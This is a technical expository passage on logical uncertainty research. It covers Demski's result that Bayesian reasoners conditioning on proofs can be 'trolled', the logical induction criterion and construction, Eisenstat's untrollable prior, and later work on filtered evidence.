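To raise the probability of φ, the troll does the same to "not φ". Some theorem has a probability of at most 1/2 given "not φ". Showing that "not φ" implies that theorem at least halves the odds on "not φ", which at least doubles the odds on φ. Six such implications raise the probability of φ from 0.11 to at least 0.89.

If PA leaves φ undecided, the troll can alternate forever, pushing the reasoner's probability for φ closer to 0 and then closer to 1 each time, so that it never converges. This requires that her probability never reach exactly 0 or 1, and it won't if her prior gives positive probability to every propositionally consistent sentence.

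The troll can do the same to sentences that PA can prove or refute, not only to undecidable ones, until someone shows the reasoner the proof or refutation. For example, the troll could use only true statements to make someone in Mersenne's position, who hasn't found a factor of the composite number 2^67 − 1, 99.9% confident that it is prime.

Ordinary Bayesian evidence rarely produces swings like these. If a reasoner has a correct model of how her evidence arises, then once her probability for φ is 1/9, the chance that it ever reaches 8/9 is at most 1/8. The same bound applies to a fall from 8/9 to 1/9, so the chance of ten such swings in a row is at most about one in a billion. The troll can produce them at will because the reasoner conditions only on the truth of each statement and has no model of why she is being shown it.

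### When the reasoner updates on provability

Demski's post also proves the result for his naturalistic updates. The troll now targets the sentence "PA doesn't refute φ", which under GLS is at least as probable as φ. For some theorem ψ, "PA doesn't refute ψ" has a probability of at most 1/2 given that PA doesn't refute φ. The troll shows that PA proves "φ implies ψ". If PA refutes φ, it proves this implication automatically, so the update rules out none of those cases. If PA doesn't refute φ, the implication means that it can't refute ψ either, which rules out at least half of those cases. The odds on "PA doesn't refute φ" therefore at least halve, and enough repetitions lower the probability of φ too. The method requires the reasoner to give some probability to PA refuting φ, and the upward version requires some probability for PA proving φ. Neither works if she is certain that PA can't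 prove or refute φ. But she can't be certain of this for every undecidable sentence, or a program could use her beliefs to separate theorems from refutable sentences. For some sentences she always gives some probability to both possibilities, and the troll can use those.

Demski must have published *All Mathematicians are Trollable* by 20 May 2016, because the links under it include posts of 20 May, 25 May and 18 June 2016. MIRI (2016) also listed it as new research in its June newsletter that year. A list of links under *An Untrollable Mathematician*, a sequel from January 2018, dates the original post to 28 January 2018, but that date probably records a later move or repost.

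### Balanced orders and weaker trolls

A reader of the post asked what would happen if the prover always followed a proof of the form "φ implies ψ" with one of the form "not φ implies ψ". The probability of φ would then move up and down within a fixed range, which seemed good enough to him.

This would work if the two effects cancelled, but the theorem only guarantees that each step changes the odds by a factor of at least 2. Suppose each downward step multiplies the odds by 0.45 and each upward step by 2. A pair of steps then multiplies them by 0.9, and after 50 such pairs a probability of 0.80 has fallen to about 0.02. The prover would have to balance the strength of the proofs as well as their number, for every open sentence at once. Even then, the beliefs would keep moving within a range instead of converging, so they would not be uniformly coherent.

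Demski hoped at first to limit the troll's computing power. The troll in the proof above has to search for theorems that the reasoner finds improbable, so perhaps some prior could resist every troll with less computing power than the reasoner. One could then guarantee convergence by using more computation for her probabilities than for her theorem prover.

His follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), closes off this route. The troll doesn't need to search for anything. It can list the theorems of PA in any order, as ψ1, ψ2, ψ3 and so on, and show "φ implies ψ1", "φ implies ψ2" and the rest. The argument is easiest to follow for a reasoner who conditions on theorems directly. Each implication is certain given "not φ", so after n of them

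odds on φ = starting odds × P(ψ1 and ψ2 and ... and ψn given φ).

The last factor can only fall as n grows. Suppose it levelled off above 0. A program could then use coin flips to choose truth values for the sentences one by one, with the probabilities P gives them once φ is assumed. With positive probability, its choices would include every theorem of PA and so form a complete and consistent extension of PA. No program can do this, by Kučera's result. So the factor goes to 0, and this single troll defeats every prior the theorem covers, for every undecidable φ.

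The troll can push the probability of φ toward 0 even if its order is completely predictable and the reasoner has much more computing power, because many small surprises can add up. Suppose she gives the first theorem probability 1/2 given φ, the next 2/3, the next 3/4, and so on. By the thousandth theorem she is 99.9% sure of what is coming, but the first 999 have divided the odds on φ by 1,000. To keep φ away from 0, her predictions would have to approach certainty fast enough for the total surprise to stay finite, and no computable prior can do that for all the theorems of PA.

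She can avoid updating on the troll's proofs by proving each theorem before the troll shows it. But if she chooses what to prove by guessing what the troll will show next, the troll still controls the order in which she sees proofs. If she is fast enough to prove the theorems first while keeping to her own order, the troll has no influence, and the outcome depends on whether her order is good.

### Taking account of who chooses the proofs

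Someone at MIRI, whose name Demski didn't remember, suggested that the real mistake is to ignore where the information comes from. Suppose a person takes ten balls from a large pit, and all are red. If she picked them at random, most of the balls in the pit are probably red. If she deliberately picked only red ones, you learn almost nothing about the proportion of red balls in the pit. Similarly, a mathematician who expects a one-sided selection of evidence against φ has little reason to change her mind when it arrives, unless it is stronger than she expected.

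Demski hadn't found a good way to model this. His follow-up doesn't rule out the ball-pit suggestion, because the reasoner in it only predicts which statements are theorems. When a statement arrives, she conditions on its being provable, but not on someone having chosen to show it at that point, which the suggestion requires. A prior that Sam Eisenstat devised by 2018 does escape the result by treating the order of announcements as evidence.

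### Misleading oneself

Demski worried that a reasoner's own theorem prover might mislead her by finding true proofs in a bad order. He was less worried about someone else feeding her misleading proofs, which few mathematicians have to deal with, and described the troll as only a personification of the bad order.

Ordinary ways of working can produce a one-sided order of proofs. A reasoner who explores a conjecture φ by deriving its consequences collects statements of the form "φ implies ψ". If she doesn't prove the consequences separately, each one she hadn't expected lowers the probability of φ. A reasoner who looks for assumptions that would prove the conjecture collects statements of the form "ψ implies φ", which tend to raise it. Even if both have the same prior and make no mistakes, their different search habits leave the first nearly certain that φ is false and the second nearly certain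 that it is true.

Demski asked what principles a reasoner could use to choose which proofs to look at next. At the time, nobody knew whether any order at all would make the probabilities converge. The results on uniform coherence needed few assumptions about the theorem prover, so a method that worked only with a carefully chosen order would have been less general.

### Demski's second thoughts

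Demski found the theorem worrying but not fatal. A reasoner who responds to proofs by conditioning is vulnerable to trolls, but it seemed that one who responds in some other way would want to change how she reasons. By June 2016, when he wrote *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he thought he had overrated conditioning. His prior solved the two-update problem, but he admitted that it gave up essentially every other property people wanted.

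One fault was the step from having a proof of φ to □φ. The reasoner plans for a future in which she holds a proof of φ, but it doesn't follow in GLS that φ is provable in that future, so she can imagine holding a proof of something unprovable. Ruling this out would require a special rule connecting her own prover to her beliefs, and that rule wouldn't automatically cover other people's provers. The updates were therefore less naturalistic than he had claimed. Miëtek Bak had made a related suggestion to use a logic with statements about particular proofs ("p is a proof of φ"), not just about whether some proof exists.

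Demski's other correction was more important. He had assumed that a reasoner approves of her future beliefs only if they equal her present probabilities conditioned on the proofs she will see. A weaker condition is enough for her to approve of her future plans:

P(φ given that her later probability for φ is p) = p.

Suppose someone is going to spend a week computing a distant digit of π. Today she assigns probability 1/10 to the digit being 7, and she can't say how each intermediate result would change her mind. But she thinks that if she ends the week 99% sure it is a 7, then 99% will be the right probability.

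The two conditions are equivalent only if she already knows exactly how she will react to each proof. A reasoner with limited computing power usually doesn't know this, because working out her reaction may take as long as the computation itself. She can therefore approve of her later beliefs even if she doesn't reach them by conditioning, and the trolling theorem applies only to reasoners who condition.

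## 2016: Logical induction and what it does about the earlier failures

Trolls can manipulate a reasoner who starts from a fixed prior and conditions it on each new proof. In September 2016, Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor described a different kind of reasoner in *Logical Induction*. They began with a test for a series of beliefs, one set for each day, and then showed that a program can pass it, whereas Demski and his successors had built a prior first and then worked out its properties.

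### Beliefs as prices

The test adapts the betting argument for coherence by considering only bettors with limited computing power. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n is the price at which she will buy or sell shares in φ that day.

A program called the deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Other programs, called traders, bet against the reasoner. Each day a trader specifies how many shares it will buy or sell at any given prices. A trader is efficiently computable if it does this on day n in time polynomial in n.

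We value a trader's holdings on day n under every assignment of truth values that is propositionally consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

For example, suppose a trader spends $5 on 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents. If the deductive process later publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even if PA never settles either sentence. Similarly, one share in the twin prime conjecture and one in its negation are always worth $1 together. The criterion therefore conflicts with the 2013 suggestion that P(A) + P(not A) could differ from 1 because some bets never pay out. Someone who thinks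 only actual payments matter could object to the criterion here.

### Finding the prices

A program can list all the efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. On day n, the construction in *Logical Induction* combines the first n traders into a single firm. The firm includes copies of each trader with loss limits of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could break a copy's limit. The copy of trader k with a limit of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b). The copies' weighted losses total at most $2, so if any one trader could make unlimited profits, the firm could too.

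The program then looks for prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. Suppose only two of its traders deal in φ. At a price of x, the first, with weight 1/2, buys 0.9 − x shares, and the second, with weight 1/4, buys 0.3 − x shares. Buying a negative number means selling. The price is 0.7, where their weighted trades cancel.

With many sentences, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees prices at which the firm either doesn't trade or buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. This requires the traders' orders to vary continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, no price would stop the trading.

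The program searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. The firm's total gain therefore stays below $1. Since the firm can't exploit the prices, neither can any efficient trader.

*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties people have wanted in a reasoner of this kind. Its construction is designed to have only two of them, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and ten others follow.

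### Any computable order of proofs

For any computable order of proofs, the price of every sentence converges. Suppose a troll could keep pushing the price of φ down to 1/9 and back up to 8/9 forever. A trader could buy a share near the bottom of each swing and sell it near the top, making about 78 cents each time without holding more than one share. That trader would exploit the prices, so the swings must eventually stop.

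The construction doesn't require the order of the theorems to be fixed in advance, because its prices on day n depend only on the theorems published by then. The troll can even look at all the earlier prices before choosing the next theorem. The prices are computable, so if the troll is a program, the resulting order is computable too. The troll may still affect where the price settles and how long that takes.

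If the published theorems eventually determine everything that PA proves, the limiting prices are coherent over PA. For example, if the price of a theorem stayed at 95 cents after its proof appeared, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 5 cents each time.

*Logical Induction* acknowledges that Demski's 2012 prior is also coherent and computable in the limit. Its related-work section credits Demski with the framework it uses and places his paper in a tradition of assigning probabilities directly to sentences, which goes back to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Gaifman in 1964. Unlike Demski's, the new construction doesn't draw random sentences. The five researchers say its main advantage is that its beliefs become reasonable well before the proofs arrive.

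The guarantees for this period include uniform coherence, under which the price on day n of the nth theorem in a quickly computable sequence goes to $1. Otherwise, a trader could keep profiting by buying underpriced theorems and waiting for their proofs. *Logical Induction* compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

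The result extends to any linear relation between truth values that a program can quickly write down. For instance, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the prices in the nth group add up to nearly $3 by day n when n is large. This holds even if it is very hard to work out which three are true.

### Revising without conditioning

A new proof rules out some of the assignments that determine what the traders' holdings are worth, which changes how much each trader can still afford to lose. The logical inductor then searches for new prices instead of conditioning yesterday's prices on the proof. If a troll shows that φ implies some doubtful theorem, the odds on φ don't have to halve. If the odds repeatedly fell after such announcements and then recovered, a trader could profit by buying φ after each fall.

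The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1 because early prices can be incoherent. For example, prices of 0.12 for "φ and ψ" and 0.01 for ψ would otherwise give a conditional probability of 12.

Conditioning every day's prices on ψ gives a logical inductor for PA with ψ as an extra axiom. Adding ψ as an axiom directly also gives one, but the two sets of beliefs can differ. This is weaker than the agreement Demski wanted when he worked on the two-update problem.

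A reasoner can also start with no axioms and condition on one more axiom of PA each day, and her conditional prices still converge. The trolling theorem doesn't apply because it assumes a fixed prior, but her underlying prices also change from day to day.

Demski's June 2016 condition for a reasoner to approve of her future beliefs is P(φ given that her later probability for φ is p) = p. Logical inductors come close to meeting it in the limit. Roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for φ, given that its later probability for φ will be above p, is at least p.

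The exact equation would fail for some sentences about prices. Let φ be "the price of this sentence on day 1,000 will be below 50 cents". If the price that day is exactly 50 cents, φ is false, so its probability given that price should be 0 instead of 1/2. The theorem avoids this with a gradual threshold, which treats a price just above p almost the same as a price of p.

### Sentences that PA can't settle

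The limiting price of an undecidable sentence is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of φ went to 0 even though PA doesn't refute φ. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total but own more and more shares. Some assignment consistent with the published theorems always makes φ true, so the highest valuation of the trader's holdings would grow without limit, and the trader would exploit the prices.

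Logical inductors violate the Gaifman condition, as Demski's prior does, because they give the consistency of PA, and every other true Π1 sentence that PA can't prove, a limiting probability below 1. This lets them give every true sentence of arithmetic a limiting probability above 0, including the Π2 sentences in the Sawin–Demski result. If a k-bit program prints a sentence that PA doesn't refute, the sentence has a limiting probability of at least C × 2^(−k), where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the sentence.

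If a program can list an infinite set of axioms and they are consistent with PA, the probability that all of them hold is also positive. *Logical Induction* credits Demski's 2012 paper with the first formal statement of this requirement.

The reasoner still becomes confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction within any length a program can specify. For every computable function f, however fast it grows, her probability on day n that no such proof has f(n) or fewer symbols goes to 1 as n increases. As under Demski's prior, she keeps some doubt about the general statement that no proof of any length reaches a contradiction.

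### Learning frequencies

Logical inductors also learn frequencies. Suppose a program can quickly list a sequence of sentences, each of which PA proves or refutes. A statistical test efficiently computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each sentence, possibly using the prices so far, and the weights must sum to infinity. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted fraction of true sentences converges to p under every such test. In that case, the price of the nth sentence on day n also converges to p.

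Suppose a reasoner kept pricing "the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7" at 7 cents, when 10% of these sentences are true and no test finds a pattern. If each share pays $1 when its sentence is true, a trader could buy 1,000 shares for $70 and receive about $100. To limit its possible losses, it would buy one share at a time and wait for each answer before buying the next. The waits may be extremely long, but the logical induction criterion sets no deadline for profits.

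If the sentences "the first digit of 3↑^n 3 is a 1" are pseudorandom with frequency log10(2), a logical inductor's prices for them converge to about 0.301, as the Benford test requires. Nobody has proved this assumption or the one in the original test. Unlike the earlier definition of an irreducible pattern, the definition of pseudorandomness sets no rate at which the frequencies must converge and allows tests that use the reasoner's own prices.

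A trader that bets on the right frequency loses only its stake when it bets wrongly on a sentence, whereas the modified Demski prior would discard a program for the same error. A trader that doesn't bet gains nothing. Another trader might buy φ and sell "not not φ" whenever φ is cheaper, without estimating how likely φ is. The same prices can therefore reflect both frequencies and logical relations, which MIRI had found hard to combine a few months earlier.

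A more general theorem lets the frequency vary from one sentence to the next. It handles the simple case of the reference class problem, in which numbers ending in 3 had their own rate. If no test detects any further pattern, the price for each group of numbers converges to that group's rate.

The general theorem also covers some sequences in which the fraction of true sentences never settles. For example, suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each cluster is assigned a distant digit of π. All the sentences in a cluster are true if its digit is even, and false otherwise. The fraction of true sentences keeps swinging because each new cluster is larger than all the earlier ones combined. Here the theorem uses only tests that place limited weight on sentences that haven't been decided yet. If the digits are hard enough to predict, the price approaches 0.5.

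A reasoner who gave probability 0.5 to each sentence in a cluster of a billion true ones will look badly calibrated afterward, even though she had no way to do better. Critch noted in his 2016 slides on *Logical Induction* that calibration seemed necessary only for bets that are settled quickly enough.

### The 90% example

In Christiano's 90% example, Demski's process leaves the short sentences about the predicate φ near 0.5 because it draws them early. Logical induction does not draw sentences at random, and a trader could exploit it if its probabilities for such sentences stayed near 0.5 forever.

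For instance, Hahn's number c belongs to the sequence

c_k = ⌊k^(k^(k^k)) × π⌋ mod 10^100,

with k = 7. Suppose that PA can settle each φ(c_k), that 90% of these sentences are true, and that no efficient test finds a pattern. If their prices stayed at 50 cents, a trader could make an average of 40 cents per share. The price of φ(c_k) on day k must therefore go to 0.9, even though every sentence in the sequence has a short description.

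This guarantee applies to the infinite sequence, not to any one sentence on a given day. We can change a logical inductor's prices in any way on finitely many days and still have a logical inductor. *Logical Induction* gives the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. The criterion would also allow a price of 0 for φ(c_7) on day 7.

The theorem on frequencies doesn't cover Christiano's original example, in which the reasoner knew the 90% rate for a finite list of sentences but her axioms left the individual sentences undecided. The theorem applies only to sentences that PA can settle, so that traders eventually learn whether their bets were right. For the original list, coherence in the limit fixes only the average probability, so the theorems on logical induction don't rule out the pattern seen in Demski's prior.

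### Running time and rates of convergence

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, presents logical induction as only a partial solution. The algorithm isn't meant for practical use. It finds prices by trying lists of fractions one by one and checking each list against every assignment of truth values to the sentences the firm trades. The full running time depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the fractions, which the construction doesn't specify. The algorithm also can't concentrate on the sentences that matter for a particular decision.

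The construction limits each trader's profits, but only very loosely. The firm gains less than $1, and the other copies can lose at most $2 together, so the copy of trader k with a loss limit of b dollars makes less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 20 with a loss limit of $1, this is about $6.3 million. If that trader makes an average of 40 cents per share by buying sentences priced at 0.5 instead of 0.9, it could buy about 16 million shares before reaching the profit limit. For trader 1,000 with the same loss limit, the profit limit has 302 digits.

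No program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to price a given theorem close to 1. Suppose a program could, for any sentence φ and any small ε, compute a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were a theorem. We could then run two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and one for an ε and a day after the computed one on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If φ isn't a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds for some small ε. Together, the searches would determine whether any given sentence is a theorem of PA, which no program can do.

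## 2018 to 2026: Treating the order of proofs as evidence

Logical induction deals with trolls by giving up the fixed prior. In January 2018, Demski reported that a reasoner can keep a computable prior, change her mind only by conditioning, and still be safe from trolls. His post *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes such a prior, which Sam Eisenstat devised. A reasoner who uses it conditions on both the truth of each sentence and its place in the order of announcements.

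### Eisenstat's construction

The process draws sentences as Demski's 2012 process does, using weights μ that are positive for every sentence and add up to 1, but its test for contradictions is weaker. It discards a sentence only if the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone show that it contradicts the earlier ones. Otherwise it adds the sentence to the end of a list that grows forever, and P(A) is the chance that A ever appears on that list. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as the order in which some source, such as a theorem prover, announces sentences. If the first proof to arrive proves φ, the reasoner conditions on "the first announced sentence is φ". If the next proves ψ, she conditions on "the second announced sentence is ψ", and so on.

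The process chooses each new entry based only on the list so far. After the reasoner has heard n sentences, her probability for A is therefore the chance that the process adds A if it starts with those n sentences already on the list. Conditioning on an announcement has the same effect as adding the announced sentence as an axiom, which is what Demski wanted when he worked on the two-update problem. In the 2012 toy case with five sentences, learning that p is true raised the probability of q to 14/19, while starting with p as an axiom gave 2/3. Learning that p was the first announcement also gives 2/3.

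Unlike the 2012 prior, this one is computable, because the test for contradictions always finishes and each sentence is almost sure to be settled within a known number of draws. If A and "not A" each have weight 2^(−20), about 2.4 million draws settle A with 99% probability. A program can work through the possible lists until those that leave A unsettled have a negligible total probability. The known tests for propositional contradictions take exponential time in the worst case, so the computation is far too slow to use.

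### A floor and a ceiling for every open sentence

A sentence φ is open if the announcements so far neither imply nor contradict it using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If φ is open, the next entry is φ with probability μ(φ)/Z, where Z is the total weight of the sentences consistent with the list. Z is at most 1, so this probability is at least μ(φ). P(φ) therefore can't fall below μ(φ) while φ is open and, by the same argument for "not φ", can't rise above 1 − μ(not φ). Both bounds hold whatever order a troll chooses for the announcements.

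The bounds are weak. If φ has weight 2^(−20), its probability can't fall below about one in a million, but a probability that starts at 1/2 could still halve 19 times. One reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn version of the result, pointed out that since the weights add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 1/100 or more. For all the others, the bounds allow swings from below 1% to above 99%. The reader found it unnatural to protect only the first few instances of a pattern S(0), S(1), S(2), ... when all of them seem alike.

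A troll usually has less power than the bounds suggest. Suppose φ and "not φ" each have weight w, and the troll announces that φ implies ψ1, ψ2 and so on, where the ψs are theorems the reasoner hasn't heard. If nothing else bears on φ, these implications lower its probability only through runs where the process draws the negation of some ψ before it draws φ. If those negations have a total weight of V, φ still has a probability of at least w/(2w + V). With w = 2^(−20), this is 1/3 when V is also 2^(−20), and about 1 in 1,000 when V is 2^(−10). Each theorem can lower the probability only in proportion to its weight, and the total weight is limited. Under ordinary conditioning on true statements, a troll could keep halving the odds on φ without limit.

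### Why the beliefs converge

Demski proves separately that the swings eventually stop, which the bounds don't show. A reader's slightly different proof in the comments is easier to follow.

If the announcements settle φ, its probability becomes 0 or 1, so suppose they never do. Choose a finite set Φ of sentences that includes φ and is large enough that the sentences outside it have a total weight below μ(φ)/100. If φ has weight 2^(−20), the sentences outside Φ have less than one part in 100 million of the total weight. On each draw, φ is more than 100 times as likely to come up as all the sentences outside Φ together, so the probability that the process draws φ before anything outside Φ is above 99%. Once φ is drawn, it is settled, because the process either accepts it or has already accepted something in Φ that rules it out.

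In those runs, the outcome for φ depends only on draws from Φ and on which combinations of truth values for the sentences in Φ the announcements have excluded. If Φ has k members, there are at most 2^k combinations, and the announcements can exclude each only once, so after some stage N they exclude no more. From then on, a new announcement can affect only the runs that leave Φ early, so it moves the probability of φ by less than one percentage point. We can make this margin as small as we like by choosing a larger Φ, so the probability converges.

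For example, suppose a troll has a surprising new theorem, "χ implies φ", where χ is outside Φ. Nearly every run settles φ before it reaches χ, so the theorem hardly matters.

In Demski's own proof, Φ contains only sentences that the source will never settle. He then has to wait until the source has settled most of the weight outside Φ. The reader's version chooses Φ by weight at the start, which avoids this wait.

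By the same argument, the limit depends only on which sentences the source eventually announces, not on their order. If two sources announce the same sentences in different orders, their announcements eventually rule out the same combinations within Φ. After that, the two reasoners' probabilities for φ differ by less than one percentage point, and a larger Φ brings them as close as we like. A troll who reorders the announcements can therefore delay convergence but not change the limit. Logical inductors have no such guarantee for sentences that PA leaves undecided.

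Demski also notes that the limit is fully coherent if the source eventually announces every logical truth. We can say more than his post does about the limit when the source announces exactly the theorems of PA. If some drawn sentences contradict one another given PA, then "these sentences are not all true" is itself a theorem, so the source eventually announces it and the propositional test catches the contradiction. In the limit, the process accepts and rejects the same sentences as the 2012 process started from PA's axioms, so the reasoner's beliefs converge to Demski's original prior relative to PA. Her limiting beliefs therefore share that prior's properties, including permanent doubt about true Π1 sentences that PA can't prove. No program can compute the stage N in general, because such a program would make that coherent limit computable.

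### What the reasoner assumes about the source

The guarantees hold for any source, but the prior assumes that the source draws its announcements at random from μ. When asked whether the source really has to behave this way, a participant in the discussion of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* answered that the reasoner only pretends that it does. Another comment called the prior's way of avoiding trolling "a bit cheaty" for this reason.

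The pretence makes the reasoner certain that, for every φ, the source will eventually announce either φ or "not φ", even though a theorem prover for PA will never announce an undecidable sentence or its negation. Suppose φ and its negation each have weight 1/1,000. The reasoner gives a probability of at most about 1/22,000 to hearing neither in 10,000 announcements. If that happens and φ is still open, she gives a probability of at least 1/500 to hearing one of them next, as she did at the start.

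Eisenstat's reasoner also can't learn that someone is selecting what she hears. In the earlier ball-pit example, a person who sees only red balls may realize that someone is picking them out, but the reasoner has no hypothesis of this kind. However many one-sided proofs she hears, she expects the next announcement to be an ordinary random draw, which keeps her from overreacting to a troll.

Conditioning on the order also weakens the 2012 prior's ability to learn from instances. Suppose a small language contains the sentence U, "for all x, S(x)", its instances, and all their negations, and each sentence has the same weight as its negation. The reasoner has heard that U implies each instance, and then hears S(0), S(1), S(2) and so on. As she hears more instances, the remaining ones have less total weight, so the process will probably settle U before it draws any of them. Half the time it accepts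 U, which implies the next instance. Otherwise it accepts "not U", which leaves the next instance at 1/2. Her probability for the next instance therefore approaches 3/4 as she hears more of them. If she conditioned only on the truth of the instances, it would approach 1.

This is because the order of announcements doesn't make U more likely. As long as S(5) is still open and U hasn't appeared, a random source is just as likely to produce S(5) at each step whether or not U comes up later. The full language contains many other general rules, which might bring the probability closer to 1, but nobody seems to have worked out how close.

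### Short sentences under the new prior

Christiano objected that the 2012 prior keeps the probabilities of short sentences near 1/2 even when the reasoner knows that 90% of a long list are true. Demski's post doesn't test Eisenstat's prior on this problem, but a small case is easy to calculate by hand.

Suppose the language contains a, b, c and their negations, and the source first announces "exactly one of a, b and c is true", written with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose also that a is one bit shorter than b and c, so it has twice the weight of either. The draws then affect a as follows.

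| First draw | Probability of the draw | Probability of a afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | 1 |
| not a | 1/4 | 0 |
| b or c | 1/4 | 0 |
| not b or not c | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The last row is 1/2 because ruling out b leaves a and c. Drawing a or "not c" then makes a true, and drawing c or "not a" makes it false. These two outcomes have equal total weight. The overall probability of a is 1/4 + 1/8, or 0.375, and the other two sentences split the rest equally, getting 0.3125 each. The announcement is symmetric in the three sentences, so a sensible answer would be 1/3 for each. If a were ten bits shorter than the others, it would get about 0.4995 and they would get about 0.25 each.

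So the bias toward 1/2 for short sentences remains. In the discussion of Hahn's note, a reader had argued that proper conditioning would give equal values, because conditioning on a statement differs from adding it as an axiom. That defense doesn't apply to Eisenstat's prior, under which the two are the same.

With a realistic list, the reasoner at first learns even less. The statement "90% of φ(1), ..., φ(10^100) are true" is far too long to write without quantifiers. If it contains quantifiers, the propositional test treats it as an unanalysed unit, so announcing it does not change the probability of any φ(n) until the source also announces logical truths that connect them. As the source does so, the reasoner's beliefs approach those of the 2012 process with the 90% statement among its axioms, which is the case Hahn analysed. Demski's reply that simple rules might move the probabilities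 of short sentences toward 0.9 also applies to this limit, and it is just as uncertain here how much those rules would help.

### Programs as constraints

If a reasoner has verified thousands of sentences printed by a powerful computer, she should become more confident in the next one even before she can check it. The modified Demski prior allowed for this by drawing programs that print whole lists of sentences, but Eisenstat's prior doesn't. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (1 February 2018) tried to fix this.

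Appel argued that programs with infinite output don't fit the new setting. Eisenstat's prior is computable because each sentence is almost sure to be settled within a known number of draws. If the process accepts a program that prints an endless list, nobody can tell in advance whether or when a sentence φ will appear on it.

Appel's alternative uses programs that check lists of sentences instead of printing them. Each program accepts or rejects a list within a time limit set by the list's length. Trusting a machine t, for example, means rejecting any list that contains both "t printed φ" and "not φ". Propositional consistency is another such constraint, and the only one in Eisenstat's original prior. The extended process is meant to learn which constraints hold.

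1. Draw a program at random. If it runs within its time limit and accepts the list so far, add it to a pool of possible constraints.
2. Draw a sentence φ. Ask every program in the pool whether the list could continue with φ, and whether it could continue with "not φ". Remove any program that runs out of time or rejects both.
3. Compare the total weight of the programs that accept only φ with the total weight of those that accept only "not φ". Add one of the two sentences at random, with probabilities in proportion to these weights.
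4. Remove the programs on the losing side, and return to step 1.

Daniel Demski pointed out a problem in an earlier version, which the weights in step 3 fix. If the process draws programs much faster than theorems arrive, the pool will always contain some that fit everything so far but disagree about the next sentence. If the process chose between them with a fair coin, it would get half of these sentences wrong forever. With weights, programs that express a true rule stay in the pool, while each program that contradicts them is removed the first time a theorem proves it wrong. If the true programs have a total weight of 0.01, the programs that contradict them can match that weight at most 100 times, because each is removed after one error and all programs together have a weight of at most 1.

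Appel hoped that these constraints could replace full propositional consistency. That would help with another weakness of Eisenstat's prior, which allows no uncertainty about "and", "or" and "not". A formula built from a few hundred simple sentences can be so complicated that no known method can tell in a reasonable time whether any truth values satisfy it. A real mathematician would be unsure whether any do, but Eisenstat's reasoner has to know. A rule that needs less computation would reject a list only if it contains φ, some other sentences, and a sentence saying that those others together imply "not φ".

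Soon after posting the idea, Appel found a flaw in it. Suppose the list contains p, q, "p implies φ" and "q implies not φ". The quick rule accepts all four sentences but then rejects both φ and "not φ", so step 2 removes it from the pool. The full propositional test would have avoided this by rejecting the fourth sentence. Under the extended prior, the reasoner therefore becomes nearly certain that the quick rule will eventually fail, even though it has held so far, when she should be able to believe that it will hold forever.

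Appel suggested letting such a run stop when neither sentence can be added, and then rescaling the probabilities of φ and "not φ" so that they add up to 1. If 30% of runs reach φ, 20% reach "not φ" and 50% stop before reaching either, φ gets a probability of 0.6. Appel said that a program could still compute these values to any accuracy in a known time, with very loose bounds, and promised to write up the proof later.

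The post is openly informal about most of the prior's other properties, some of which are strange. Since the pool keeps growing, the reasoner expects the future to follow more rules than the past. She also can't easily believe that neither φ nor "not φ" will be announced for an astronomically long time, because the method depends on settling every sentence by a known stage. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the prior to predict what a source will announce next.

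### Learning how a speaker behaves

In March 2020, Demski gave a reason to doubt that any such extension can learn much about its source. *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* continues the work on trolls with an argument about a listener and a speaker. The listener distinguishes "X is true" from "the speaker claims X", and she trusts the speaker completely, so she is certain of X given that the speaker claims it. Her prior is computable and gives nonzero probability to every efficient program the speaker might be following.

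Suppose the speaker follows a program that lists the theorems of PA. Each announcement fits this hypothesis, so after enough of them the listener's probability for it can rise above 1/2, say to 0.6. Under this hypothesis, the speaker will eventually claim every theorem. The listener therefore gives probability at least 0.6 to the speaker eventually claiming any given theorem and, because she trusts the speaker, at least 0.6 to the theorem itself. Every refutable sentence then gets at most 0.4, since its negation is a theorem. A program that computed her beliefs could therefore separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do, so her beliefs can't be computable.

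The listener doesn't need to know that the speaker is reciting theorems of PA. She only needs to become confident in some program that happens to list them. A Bayesian reasoner can't believe a hypothesis today and discover its consequences later, because once a hypothesis has probability 0.6, everything that follows from it has probability at least 0.6. This is the reply to the objection that the difficulty is not honesty but the fact that nobody can work out everything a program will ever print. Logical inductors avoid the contradiction because their prices on a given day don't have to respect consequences they haven't yet worked out.

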